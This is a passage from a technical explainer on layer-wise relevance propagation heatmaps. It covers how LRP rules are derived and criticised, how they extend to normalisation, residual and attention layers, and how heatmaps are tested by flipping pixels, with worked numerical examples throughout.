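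Bach and colleagues suggested that this would remove negative relevance in particular because a small total often results from large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, as with 2 and −1.99. Units with such totals send large messages of both signs. If they produce much of the negative relevance in a heatmap, damping them will make the heatmap more positive and less detailed. Bach and colleagues checked this on only a few images and called their argument qualitative. The alpha-beta heatmaps were mostly positive because β = −1 limits how much negative relevance each unit can send.

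The amount of negative relevance in a heatmap depends on the propagation rule as well as on the network. An alpha-beta heatmap with almost no negative relevance therefore doesn't show that almost nothing in the network counted against the class.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether LRP was just detecting edges. In a photograph of a table lamp in front of heavily patterned wallpaper, the wallpaper received little relevance despite its many strong edges. This is encouraging, because much of a deconvnet or guided backpropagation picture comes from the photograph itself, but they showed the effect in only three heatmaps.

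Bach and colleagues also reported that the heatmaps for two photographs of toilet paper failed to pick out anything distinctive. The network's scores for the class were already low, and the researchers said they expected a weaker classifier to produce less convincing heatmaps. This explanation is plausible, since a low score leaves little evidence to display, but it could excuse any bad heatmap, including one that is unclear because LRP failed to find the evidence the network used.

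## Where the relevance rules come from and how to choose among them

Many propagation rules satisfy conservation, and Bach and colleagues chose among them largely by trying them out. Other researchers have since looked for a theory that would identify the right rule. Their work explains what each rule assumes, but it hasn't settled which one to use.

### LRP-0 is gradient times input

On the example network, f = 4·h1 − h2 + 2·h3, LRP-0 and gradient times input both gave (6, −5) for the input (2, 1). The two methods agree in every ReLU network. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit Shrikumar and colleagues with noticing this in 2016, and also cite Kindermans and colleagues (2016) and Ancona and colleagues (2018) for the result.

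The proof works down from the output. Suppose that the relevance of each unit in some layer is its output times the derivative of the score with respect to that output: R_j = h_j·g_j, where g_j = ∂f/∂h_j. This holds at the top, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. LRP-0 then gives unit i in the layer below

R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j)·h_j·g_j = x_i · Σ_j w_ij·(h_j / z_j)·g_j

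An active ReLU has h_j = z_j and an inactive one has h_j = 0, so the ratio h_j/z_j is 1 or 0, which is also the slope of the ReLU. By the chain rule, the sum is therefore ∂f/∂x_i, and R_i = x_i·∂f/∂x_i. The same step applies to each layer below, down to the pixels.

In the example network, the sums are the derivatives from the first section, 3 for x1 and −5 for x2, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 6 and −5 again.

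The equality still holds when the network has biases, because z_j includes them, but neither method assigns the biases' share of the score to the pixels. When Gibaru and Nyiri applied LRP-0 to VGG-16 on 200 photographs, the biases absorbed 92% of the score on average. Half of the relevance in the heatmaps was negative, and the positive and negative values largely cancelled.

Bach and colleagues stressed that LRP doesn't use derivatives, and its formula does need only the weights and the stored outputs. But in a ReLU network, dividing a unit's output by its input sum gives the derivative anyway. The ratio and the derivative differ for curved activation functions. A hyperbolic tangent unit with an input sum of 2 has an output of 0.96, so LRP-0 uses the ratio 0.48, while the slope is only 0.07. The gradient nearly vanishes because the unit is close to its maximum, but LRP-0 still passes relevance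 through it.

So in ReLU networks, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as the gradient. For example, its heatmap can jump when the score doesn't. Near the input (2, 2), the example network has a score of about −4. If x1 is slightly larger than x2, h1 is active and the relevances are about (6, −10). If x1 is slightly smaller, h3 is active and they are about (−6, 2). Both pairs add up to −4, but x1 has changed from evidence for the class to evidence against it. Gibaru and Nyiri proved that z-plus heatmaps, unlike those of LRP-0, change continuously when a single ReLU switches on or off. Heatmaps from every rule can still jump when a different unit becomes the largest in a max-pooling region.

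### Expanding each unit around a root point

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that propagation rules had been chosen mainly by heuristics, and tried to derive them from calculus. A Taylor expansion of the whole network needs a reference image with a score of zero, which is hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one unit at a time, and the reference point for a single unit can be found with simple algebra.

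The method treats the relevance R_j of a unit as a function of the unit's inputs. It picks a root point x̃, a set of inputs at which this function is zero, and sends input i the message

R_{i←j} = (∂R_j/∂x_i at x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i)

Each input's relevance is thus the difference between its actual value and its value at the root, multiplied by the unit's derivative with respect to that input. For example, the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) outputs 1 at the input (2, 1), and we assume its relevance is also 1. When the unit is active, its derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 1 and −1. Any point where x1 = x2 can serve as a root, and each rule finds one by moving from (2, 1) in a different direction.

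| Rule | Direction of the search | Root | Relevance of x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Shrink all inputs in proportion | (0, 0) | 2, −1 |
| z-plus | Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (1, 1) | 1, 0 |
| w² | Go straight to the nearest root | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Pixel-layer rule, for values from 0 to 2 | Move each input towards the end of its range that lowers the unit | (4/3, 4/3) | 2/3, 1/3 |

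All four rules conserve the relevance of 1, but they differ on x2, which has a negative weight. LRP-0 compares x2 = 1 with a reference value of 0. Since x2 is higher than that and lowers the unit's output, it counts as evidence against. The w² rule uses a reference value of 1.5, and because x2 is lower than that, it counts as evidence in favour. Both results are arithmetically correct for their reference values.

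Montavon and colleagues chose roots according to the values that the inputs can take. Hidden units in a ReLU network are never negative, and the z-plus rule keeps the root in that range. Pixels can be negative, but they have a lowest value l and a highest value u. The pixel-layer rule uses these limits:

R_{i←j} = (x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − u_i·w_ij⁻) / Σ_i (x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − u_i·w_ij⁻) · R_j

Here w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w_ij⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. For h1, the numerator terms are 2 and −1 + 2 = 1, which give shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The rule also fixes the coding problem with blank pixels in handwritten digits, because it depends only on how far a pixel is from the upper and lower limits of its range. Recoding the pixels therefore makes no difference as long as the limits move with them.

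Applying the method to higher layers requires an expression for how a hidden unit's relevance depends on its inputs, which is not obvious in a deep network. Montavon and colleagues assumed that the relevance is approximately the unit's output times a positive constant, R_j = h_j·c_j. The constant cancels out of the propagation rule, so it need not be calculated. Samek and colleagues showed that the z-plus rule then gives the units below relevances of roughly the same form, with a factor c_i that depends only weakly on the unit's own output. The z-plus rule can therefore be repeated layer by layer down to the first layer, where the pixel-layer rule replaces it.

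Montavon and colleagues wanted heatmaps to be "consistent", meaning that the relevances add up to the score and none is negative. They pointed out that this assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence, and that consistency, like conservation alone, isn't enough to identify a good heatmap.

### What the derived rules produced

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained a network with 400 hidden units to output 100 if one digit was from 0 to 3, next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and 0 if neither was from 0 to 3. All the methods they compared put most of the relevance on the digit from 0 to 3. But squared gradients also highlighted the empty border of the image, and expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large part of the score. The w² rule produced blurred heatmaps that didn't line up well with the strokes, while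 the pixel-layer rule produced heatmaps that covered the whole digit.

In a deeper network for the same task, they also trained a separate small model to predict each unit's relevance instead of assuming the constant c_j. The heatmaps were of similar quality, so the simpler assumption caused little visible loss in this case.

Montavon and colleagues then applied z-plus and the pixel-layer rule to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and a motorcycle's wheels, but not the grass behind the motorcycle. For a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance went to the background. They wrote that the scene confused "the network and the heatmapping procedure", but we can't tell from the heatmap which of the two went wrong.

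Montavon and colleagues compared deep Taylor decomposition with the older rules and found advantages to each. The alpha-beta setting that worked well for CaffeNet gave heatmaps that were too sparse for GoogLeNet and too negative for the digits, while the deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar in all three cases. But the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and tended to assign less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image, which Montavon and colleagues left for future work to explain.

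### Does the freedom to choose roots undermine the derivation?

For the example unit, any root (t, t) gives relevances of 2 − t for x1 and t − 1 for x2, so one can choose t to justify any pair of numbers that adds up to 1. Requiring non-negative relevances limits t to between 1 and 2 but still allows every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

The z-plus rule doesn't follow Montavon and colleagues' own advice that a good root should be close to the input, which would remove the freedom in choosing one. For the input (2, 1), the z-plus root (1, 1) is at a distance of 1, while the w² root (1.5, 1.5) is only 0.71 away and is also non-negative. They restricted the z-plus search to one line because the nearest root within a limited range can be hard to find, so they chose the rule for convenience as well as on principle.

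Sixt and Landgraf gave a general argument against the theory. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and the first-order expansion is exact only if the root is in the same region as the input. They proved that going layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions. The method also doesn't ensure that the roots stay inside them. For example, the factor c_j may be constant near the input but quite different at the root.

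They also objected to Montavon and colleagues' condition that no bias be positive. Under this condition, an input of all zeros gives an output of zero and is therefore a root, but the slope there can also be zero, in which case an expansion around that point assigns no relevance. For example, the unit ReLU(x − 1) has zero output and zero slope at x = 0. To explain its output at x = 3, a usable root has to be at x = 1, where the unit switches on.

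Their main theoretical result covers two cases:

- If the roots stay fixed while the input moves a little, the relevances take the form of the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input again, although deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to give something more stable than the gradient.
- If the roots move with the input, their movement enters the derivatives that the next layer down uses. Since the theory hardly restricts this movement, Sixt and Landgraf concluded that it could justify any explanation whatsoever.

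In practice, though, researchers use the ready-made rules and never compute how the roots move, so the result doesn't show that z-plus heatmaps are arbitrary. It does remove a theoretical reason for trusting them. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview that called LRP trustworthy because of its "theoretical underpinning", but the derivation can't justify that trust if it would equally justify a contradictory heatmap. They compare the derivation unfavourably with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players, where four conditions allow only one solution.

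Sixt and Landgraf also tested where the roots fall, using an untrained network with three layers of ten units and 1,000 random inputs. For every rule they tried, some roots had a different gradient from the input and so lay in a different linear region. Some roots had the same network output as the input, so they couldn't serve as a neutral reference. An untrained network is enough to refute a claim about all ReLU networks. Sixt and Landgraf expected deeper networks to do worse because they have many more regions. However, the experiment doesn't measure how much a misplaced root changes the heatmap of a trained classifier.

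Smooth activation functions would avoid the problem of separate regions, but a good approximation might need many more terms. Each layer would also add another order of derivatives, and Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to tell how these higher derivatives would behave. They wrote that they had no solution to the theory's problems.

### A derivation from optimal transport

In 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri proposed an approach that needs no roots. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections, subject to conservation. Many flows satisfy conservation, so they choose the one closest to a reference taken from the forward pass, such as the contributions z_ij. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Similar problems arise in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one distribution to another as efficiently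 as possible.

Gibaru and Nyiri proved that exactly one flow has a relative entropy of zero, and that it divides each unit's relevance in the proportions of the reference. A reference made of all the signed contributions gives LRP-0, one made of only the positive contributions gives z-plus, and one that weights positive and negative contributions separately gives LRP-alpha-beta. At h1, where the contributions are 2 and −1, the signed reference gives relevances of 2 and −1, and the positive one gives 1 and 0.

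The theorem gives the rules a common basis, but the result depends entirely on the reference, much as it depended on the root before. A minimum of zero means that the flow copies the reference's proportions. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem doesn't determine which reference to use or guarantee that the heatmap is faithful to the network.

The framework can also produce new rules. LRP divides relevance one unit at a time, starting from the output, without using the layers further down. Sinkhorn relevance propagation finds the flow closest to the reference across all connections at once. Suppose one input of 1 feeds two hidden units with weights of 1, and these feed the output with weights of 4 and 1, for a score of 5. LRP splits the score using only the last layer, so it sends 4 through the first hidden unit and 1 through the second. The Sinkhorn rule sends 10/3 and 5/3 because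 it also uses the first layer, where both units receive the same input.

The Sinkhorn rule can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. If the first hidden unit's output becomes nine times larger and its outgoing weight nine times smaller, the function doesn't change. The z-plus rule still sends 4 through that unit, but the amount the Sinkhorn rule sends rises from 10/3 to 30/7. On VGG-16, the Sinkhorn rule also took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 for z-plus.

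### LRP-gamma and composites

LRP-gamma lies between LRP-0 and z-plus. For a unit without a bias, it divides relevance by

R_{i←j} = x_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_i x_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) · R_j

A positive γ gives extra weight to positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. With γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus. For h1 with γ = 1, the weighted contributions are 4 and −1, so the relevances are 4/3 and −1/3, compared with 2 and −1 under LRP-0. The larger denominator also makes contributions less likely to cancel and produce huge messages.

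In deep Taylor decomposition, γ = 1 corresponds to the root (2/3, 2/3), which lies between the roots for LRP-0 and z-plus. But Sixt and Landgraf point out that the roots for LRP-gamma can also have negative values, which a ReLU can't produce. The argument for z-plus had been that it keeps the root in the permitted range, and LRP-gamma doesn't guarantee this.

Montavon and other LRP researchers proposed LRP-gamma in a 2019 overview, as part of a composite that also uses LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon. A composite applies different rules at different depths. Rules can be mixed this way because conservation only restricts how relevance passes from one layer to the next. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters in the example network, whose score is 1.

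| Rule at the output | Rule at the hidden units | Relevance of x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | 6, −5 |
| LRP-0 | LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 10/3, −7/3 |
| LRP-0 | z-plus | 2, −1 |
| z-plus | z-plus | 1, 0 |

The relevances in every row sum to the score, but the evidence against the class ranges from −5 to 0. In the third row, LRP-0 gives the hidden units relevances of 4, −3 and 0. The z-plus rule then passes all of h1's 4 to x1 and splits h2's −3 into −2 and −1. The relevance at x2 is negative because LRP-0, applied at the output, had already given h2 negative relevance for lowering the score.

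Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) studied a composite of this kind, which Sixt and Landgraf describe as using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and z-plus in the convolutional ones. The composite's heatmaps changed with the class being explained, whereas heatmaps made with z-plus in every layer hardly change. The example network behaves the same way. Its other output, g = h1 − 5·h2, equals −14. For g, the composite gives (−9, −5), a different pattern from the (2, −1) for f. Using z-plus throughout gives (−14, 0), which highlights only x1, as (1, 0) did for f.

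Sixt and Landgraf accept that this is an improvement but think it relies on the layout of convolutional networks, in which distant parts of the image mix very little. According to them, z-plus still produces a fixed pattern in the convolutional layers, and LRP-0 can only strengthen or weaken parts of that pattern. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the choice of class can affect the heatmap only on an 8 by 8 grid. A composite heatmap may therefore show roughly where the evidence for a class is, but its fine detail would look the same for another class.

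### Choosing a rule by how the heatmap looks

LRP's developers have openly used the appearance of heatmaps as a guide. Montavon and colleagues wrote that researchers typically set alpha and epsilon so that the heatmaps have "the desired quality". Samek and colleagues called the heatmaps from their recommended setting "nice-looking", and concluded that no single rule suits every model and dataset. The 2019 overview advised users to inspect the properties of the network's layers and to ask people which explanation they found easiest to understand.

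It is reasonable to consider readability when choosing a rule, because heatmaps are meant for people. LRP-0 heatmaps of VGG-16 alternate between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, which makes them hard to read and of little use even if every number is correct.

Choosing a rule by eye is unreliable because people judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, one rule might highlight the watermark while another spreads relevance over the horse. Someone choosing by eye would probably pick the second rule and miss the classifier's reliance on the watermark, which is the kind of information that makes a heatmap useful. Guided backpropagation has the same problem, since its images can look convincing but reveal little about the decision.

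Measurements can narrow the choice of rule but may not settle it. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that LRP-0 did barely better than a random heatmap in a test that blurs patches of the image, while z-plus and their corrected version of alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = −1, both scored 0.431. Despite the equal scores, the alpha-beta heatmaps contained 20% negative relevance, which marks parts of a photograph as evidence against the class, and the z-plus heatmaps contained none.

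That disagreement comes from the rules, so inspecting the heatmaps more closely won't resolve it. A user who wants to know what counted against a class needs a rule that can show negative relevance, which z-plus can't show for a positive score, however clear its heatmaps are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should report them with the heatmap. For LRP, this means stating the rule and its parameters for every layer.

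Choosing between relevance rules by how their heatmaps look seems defensible when the rules have done equally well on independent tests and suit the question at hand, provided that the researcher fixes the rule before looking at the cases to be explained. Researchers who adjust the rule until the heatmap covers the object can't then cite the heatmap as evidence that the network used the object.

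## Relevance rules for pooling, normalisation, skip connections and attention

The rules so far divide a unit's relevance according to what each input added to the unit's total. This works only if the total is a sum with a separate term for each input. In 2·x1 + 3·x2, x1 contributes 2·x1 whatever the value of x2, but in x1·x2 or x1/x2, no part of the output comes from x1 alone. Convolutional networks contain some layers that multiply, divide or select among their inputs, and transformers do so in every block.

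### Max pooling

Average pooling is a sum with equal weights, so the basic rule applies to it directly. For max pooling, all the relevance usually goes to the largest value, just as the gradient does in backpropagation. In the five-pixel example, a region with the values 2 and 1 passes all its relevance to the 2. This seems right, since a small change to the 1 has no effect on the output, but it also means heatmaps can change abruptly when a different value becomes the largest.

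The alternative is to share the relevance in proportion to the values, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 here. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) covers both choices by adding an exponent to the contributions in the basic rule, as (w_ij·x_i)^p. Setting p = 1 gives the proportional shares, p = 2 gives 4/5 and 1/5, and as p grows the largest value's share approaches 1. Sharing makes the heatmap steadier, but it also gives relevance to values that the network discarded.

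### Local renormalisation

The networks of Krizhevsky and colleagues and of Zeiler and Fergus include a step that evens out contrast between feature maps. It divides each unit by a quantity that grows with the activity of its neighbours:

y_k = x_k / (1 + b·Σ_i x_i²)^c

Here b and c are constants, and the sum includes x_k itself. The neighbours lower y_k without adding a term to it. The simplest solution is to treat the divisor as a constant and pass all the relevance to x_k, which ignores the neighbours.

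Binder and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion instead. They compared the actual input with one where all the neighbours are zero. The derivatives with respect to the neighbours vanish at that second point, so they took the derivatives at the actual input:

y_k ≈ x_k / (1 + b·x_k²)^c − 2bc·Σ_{j≠k} x_k·x_j² / (1 + b·Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

The first term is for x_k, and the sum contains one term for each neighbour. For example, let b = c = 1, and let x_k and its only neighbour both equal 1. The terms are 1/2 and −2/9, which add up to 0.28, compared with a true output of 0.33. Dividing each term by their total gives x_k a share of 9/5 and the neighbour −4/5, so the neighbour counts as evidence against whatever y_k supports.

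To test the Taylor rule, Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score. A smaller area means the heatmap better identifies the pixels that matter to the score. On 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the Taylor rule reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with LRP-epsilon at ε = 0.01, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with LRP-alpha-beta at α = 2 and β = −1. On ImageNet it reduced the area by 26.84 with ε = 0.01 and by 35.84 with ε = 1, but increased it by 8.47 with ε = 100 and made almost no difference with alpha-beta. The benefit therefore depends on the rules used in the other layers. For ImageNet, they report only the changes in area, so it is hard to judge how large these gains are.

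### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, which later networks use instead, shifts and rescales each feature map. After training it uses a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes y = g·(z − μ)/σ + s, where z is the output of the convolution and g and s are learned constants. This is a linear function of z, so one can merge it into the convolution. The weights w become g·w/σ, and the bias b becomes g·(b − μ)/σ + s.

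Suppose a filter has weights (1, −3) and no bias, and its input is (2, 1), so that z = −1. With mean μ = −2, standard deviation σ = 0.5, scale g = 1 and shift s = 0, the normalised output is (−1 + 2)/0.5 = 2. Merging the normalisation into the filter gives weights (2, −6) and a bias of 4, and the output is again 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

LRP-0 gives the inputs the same relevance whether or not batch normalisation is merged into the preceding layer, but the z-plus rule doesn't. Suppose the output has a relevance of 2. In the merged layer, the positive terms are 4 from the first input and 4 from the bias, so each receives a relevance of 1. If batch normalisation remains a separate layer, it computes 2·z + 4, where z is the preceding layer's output and 2·z is −2. Only the bias is positive, so it absorbs all the relevance and none reaches the pixels.

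Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists batch normalisation among the layers where LRP violates this requirement, and credits earlier researchers with the remedy of merging the layer into an adjacent linear one. Merging settles which of the equivalent networks to explain, but the LRP rule still depends on how the network is implemented.

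### Skip connections

Residual networks, or ResNets, add the input of a block to the block's output, y = x + F(x), so that the signal can bypass the block. Because this is a sum, the basic rule applies unchanged and divides relevance between the two branches in proportion to their values. If x = 3 and F(x) = 1, the skip branch receives three quarters and the block one quarter. The block's share then passes back through the block to x, where it is added to the skip branch's share.

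As with any sum, the messages become very large when the branches nearly cancel, for example when x = 3 and F(x) = −2.9. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the branches' absolute values, which gives shares of 0.51 and 0.49. This keeps the messages small and conserves relevance, but Bach and colleagues had used this kind of division as their example of a bad solution. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) also proposes a way to conserve relevance in these networks.

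### Why attention and layer normalisation break conservation

A transformer represents an image or text as a sequence of tokens, which are image patches or pieces of words, with a vector for each. An attention head computes a weighted average for each token j:

o_j = Σ_i a_ji·v_i

An attention head computes a value vector v_i from each token i. It computes the weights a_ji by comparing a query vector from token j with a key vector from every token i and applying a softmax to the results. A convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas in attention the network computes both factors of each product a_ji v_i from the input.

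Gradient times input counts the product of an attention weight *a* and a value *v* twice. If *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 4, the product is 2. The derivative with respect to *v* is 0.5, so *v* receives a relevance of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The derivative with respect to *a* is 4, so *a* also receives 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the total is 4. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the error for a whole attention head and showed that it depends on how the scores before the softmax vary together with the token vectors.

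Ali and colleagues found a more severe failure in layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. The activations (3, 1) become (1, −1), and so do (6, 2). Scaling all the inputs by the same factor therefore barely changes the output, and gradient times input, which adds up to the rate of that change, is almost zero in total. They showed that the fraction of relevance left after the layer is ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, only about a millionth remains. Layer normalisation can't be merged like batch normalisation, because it computes a new standard deviation for every input.

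Ali and colleagues solved both problems by holding the attention weights and the standard deviation constant during the backward pass. The attention and normalisation layers are then linear, and LRP-0 applies. In code, this only requires marking those quantities as constants and running gradient times input.

On two of their models, the relevances then added up to nearly the class score, and they attributed the small errors to biases. They also tested the explanations on nine datasets by starting from an empty input and restoring the most relevant parts first. For sentences from film reviews, the area under the curve of the correct class's probability was 0.847 with gradient times input, 0.855 with only the attention weights held constant, 0.907 with only the standard deviation in layer normalisation held constant, and 0.908 with both held constant. Holding both constant gave the highest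 score on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the change to layer normalisation.

### AttnLRP

If the attention weights are held constant, queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation omits why the network attended to one token rather than another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives rules for propagating relevance through the weights as well.

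Each term a·v in the attention layer's weighted average first receives its proportional share of the output's relevance, which the rule then splits equally between a and v. The argument for splitting equally uses Shapley values, since the product is zero if either factor is missing.

For the softmax they used a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

R_i = x_i·(R'_i − s_i·Σ_j R'_j)

Here x_i is an input to the softmax, s_i the corresponding output, and R'_i the relevance of that output. If the inputs are (2, 0), the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The first input then receives 2·(1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. A bias term absorbs the remaining 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N for each, which doesn't come from the input. Earlier methods forced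 exact conservation here and could give relevance to an input of zero, and the next rule then divided by that zero. In one example their relevances reached 10^15, while those of AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

For layer normalisation, they arrived at essentially the same rule as Ali and colleagues, now derived from a Taylor expansion around zero.

The table shows some of their results. The first three columns of figures give the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. The last column gives the fraction of questions for which the most relevant token lay in the correct answer. Higher values are better in every column.

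| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| The same with LRP-gamma | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

In the vision transformer, AttnLRP also used LRP-gamma in the linear and convolutional layers, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage (fourth row). The new attention rules added only 0.13. They seem to matter more in the language models, particularly Mixtral, which uses another softmax to choose among groups of units. Achtibat and colleagues say that users must tune γ for each vision transformer.

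### Does the order of multiplication matter?

You et al. showed that the relevance assigned by the halving rule depends on how a network groups its products. For example, if 2·3·4 = 24 is computed as (2·3)·4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two factors receive 6 each. If it is computed as 2·(3·4), the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. They confirmed this on two small attention networks without a softmax that computed the same function in different orders. The correlation between the networks' AttnLRP heatmaps was only 0.79.

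In a standard transformer the softmax comes between the two products, so their order can't be swapped. The example is still a fair objection to the claim that the halving rule follows from principle. Applying the Shapley argument to all three factors at once gives each of them 8, and the result depends on order only because the halving rule handles one product at a time. You et al. suggest propagating relevance through larger blocks of attention in one step, much like merging batch normalisation.

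They also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is masked. For the 2018 language model BERT on sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' treatment of attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the correlations were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences, however, in a test that removed many words in order of relevance. Like occlusion, leave-one-out can miss evidence that appears twice, so I wouldn't treat the lower correlation as proof that AttnLRP is wrong, but it does cast doubt on whether passing relevance through the softmax is always an improvement.

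### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of layers

Each new type of layer has so far required a new rule and usually new code. Lee and Millan Arias proposed DynamicLRP in December 2025 to avoid this. Deep learning software breaks every network into elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products, and records them in a computation graph for backpropagation. DynamicLRP defines relevance rules for 47 of these operations and applies them along the same graph.

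The software stores only the values it needs to compute derivatives. The derivative of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1, so the software doesn't keep the terms, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues down the graph until it finds stored values, and recomputes the missing terms from those. The paper calls this postponed step a "promise".

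They checked 15 networks for images, text and sound, and had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs, or 99.92%. This coverage doesn't measure the quality of the explanations, so they tested that on two language models that answer questions by selecting part of a text. The most relevant token lay within the model's own answer for 97.47% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 98.64% with Flan-T5-large. It lay within the correct answer for 93.70% and 95.06%, respectively, but the model's own answer is the better standard for an explanation of what the model did.

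On the convolutional network VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in a pixel-removal test, against 1.69 for an existing LRP library. On a vision transformer it tied with AttnLRP at 1.46, and was faster but used more memory. Lee and Millan Arias had set their rules to imitate AttnLRP's and skipped the softmax, so the tie is unsurprising. They also used a γ of 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for other linear layers, so users of a general LRP program still have to choose the rules.

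### Uses in language models

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the importance of individual attention heads, stopping the backward pass at the heads instead of continuing to the words. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) used LRP to approximate activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the output. Patching every component is slow, so a common shortcut estimates the effects from gradients. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects. Replacing the gradients with LRP coefficients raised the correlation to 0.956.

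Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find the neurons most relevant to a small language model's prediction that ice bears live in the "Arctic". One neuron responded to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated another neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This experiment is better evidence than the relevance score alone because it shows that changing the neurons changed the output.

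## Testing heatmaps by removing pixels and on cases with a known answer

Researchers usually test a heatmap by altering the pixels it marks as relevant and checking whether the class score falls. Zeiler and Fergus had done something similar when they slid a grey square across a photograph, but they covered one place at a time and didn't use a heatmap to choose it.

### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

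Bach and colleagues tested LRP-0 in this way on 1,011 handwritten threes and 983 fours, using their ReLU network with 99.2% accuracy. Because they had coded black as 1 and white as −1, they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. Nearly every pixel is close to black or white, so a flip turns ink into blank paper or the reverse. Pixels in photographs have no such opposite, and Bach and colleagues pointed out that a grey box might hide a flower but wouldn't hide a grey road.

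Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance first made the average score for the correct digit fall sharply, while starting with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero made it fall only very slowly. So the heatmaps separated pixels that strongly affected the network's score from pixels that had little effect on it.

They also flipped only blank pixels, again starting with the most relevant, and the score still fell fast. Flipping the most relevant pixels of a three turned it into an eight. This result supports the heatmaps that had marked the gaps on the left of a three as evidence, and it is the main reason Bach and colleagues refused to grade heatmaps against the outline of the object. That standard would have counted relevance on the gaps as an error.

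The researchers also tested negative relevance by computing heatmaps of threes for the class "8" and flipping the most negative pixels. After enough flips, the network classified the threes as eights. The method worked less well for turning fours into nines. The result looked like a noisy blob on a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

Some of this success follows from arithmetic. Flipping a pixel changes it by −2 times its value. As long as the network behaves like a linear function, the score changes by −2 times the product of the pixel's gradient and value. In a ReLU network, that product is the pixel's LRP-0 relevance. For a purely linear classifier, flipping the most relevant pixels first therefore lowers the score as fast as possible. But a flip is a large change, and a real network may not stay linear across it. In the small network, f = 4·h1 − h2 + 2·h3, the input (2,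 1) has a score of 1 and LRP-0 relevances of 6 and −5. Flipping x2 raises the score to 11, as its relevance predicts. Flipping x1 should lower the score to −11, but it rises to 6 because h3 becomes active. The results on digits are evidence that such nonlinear effects didn't dominate in the larger network.

Bach and colleagues did not compare LRP with any other method in this test. They acknowledged that digits give their method a slight advantage, because a network can learn digits well and probably learns much the same strokes and gaps that people use to recognise them.

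### The area over the perturbation curve

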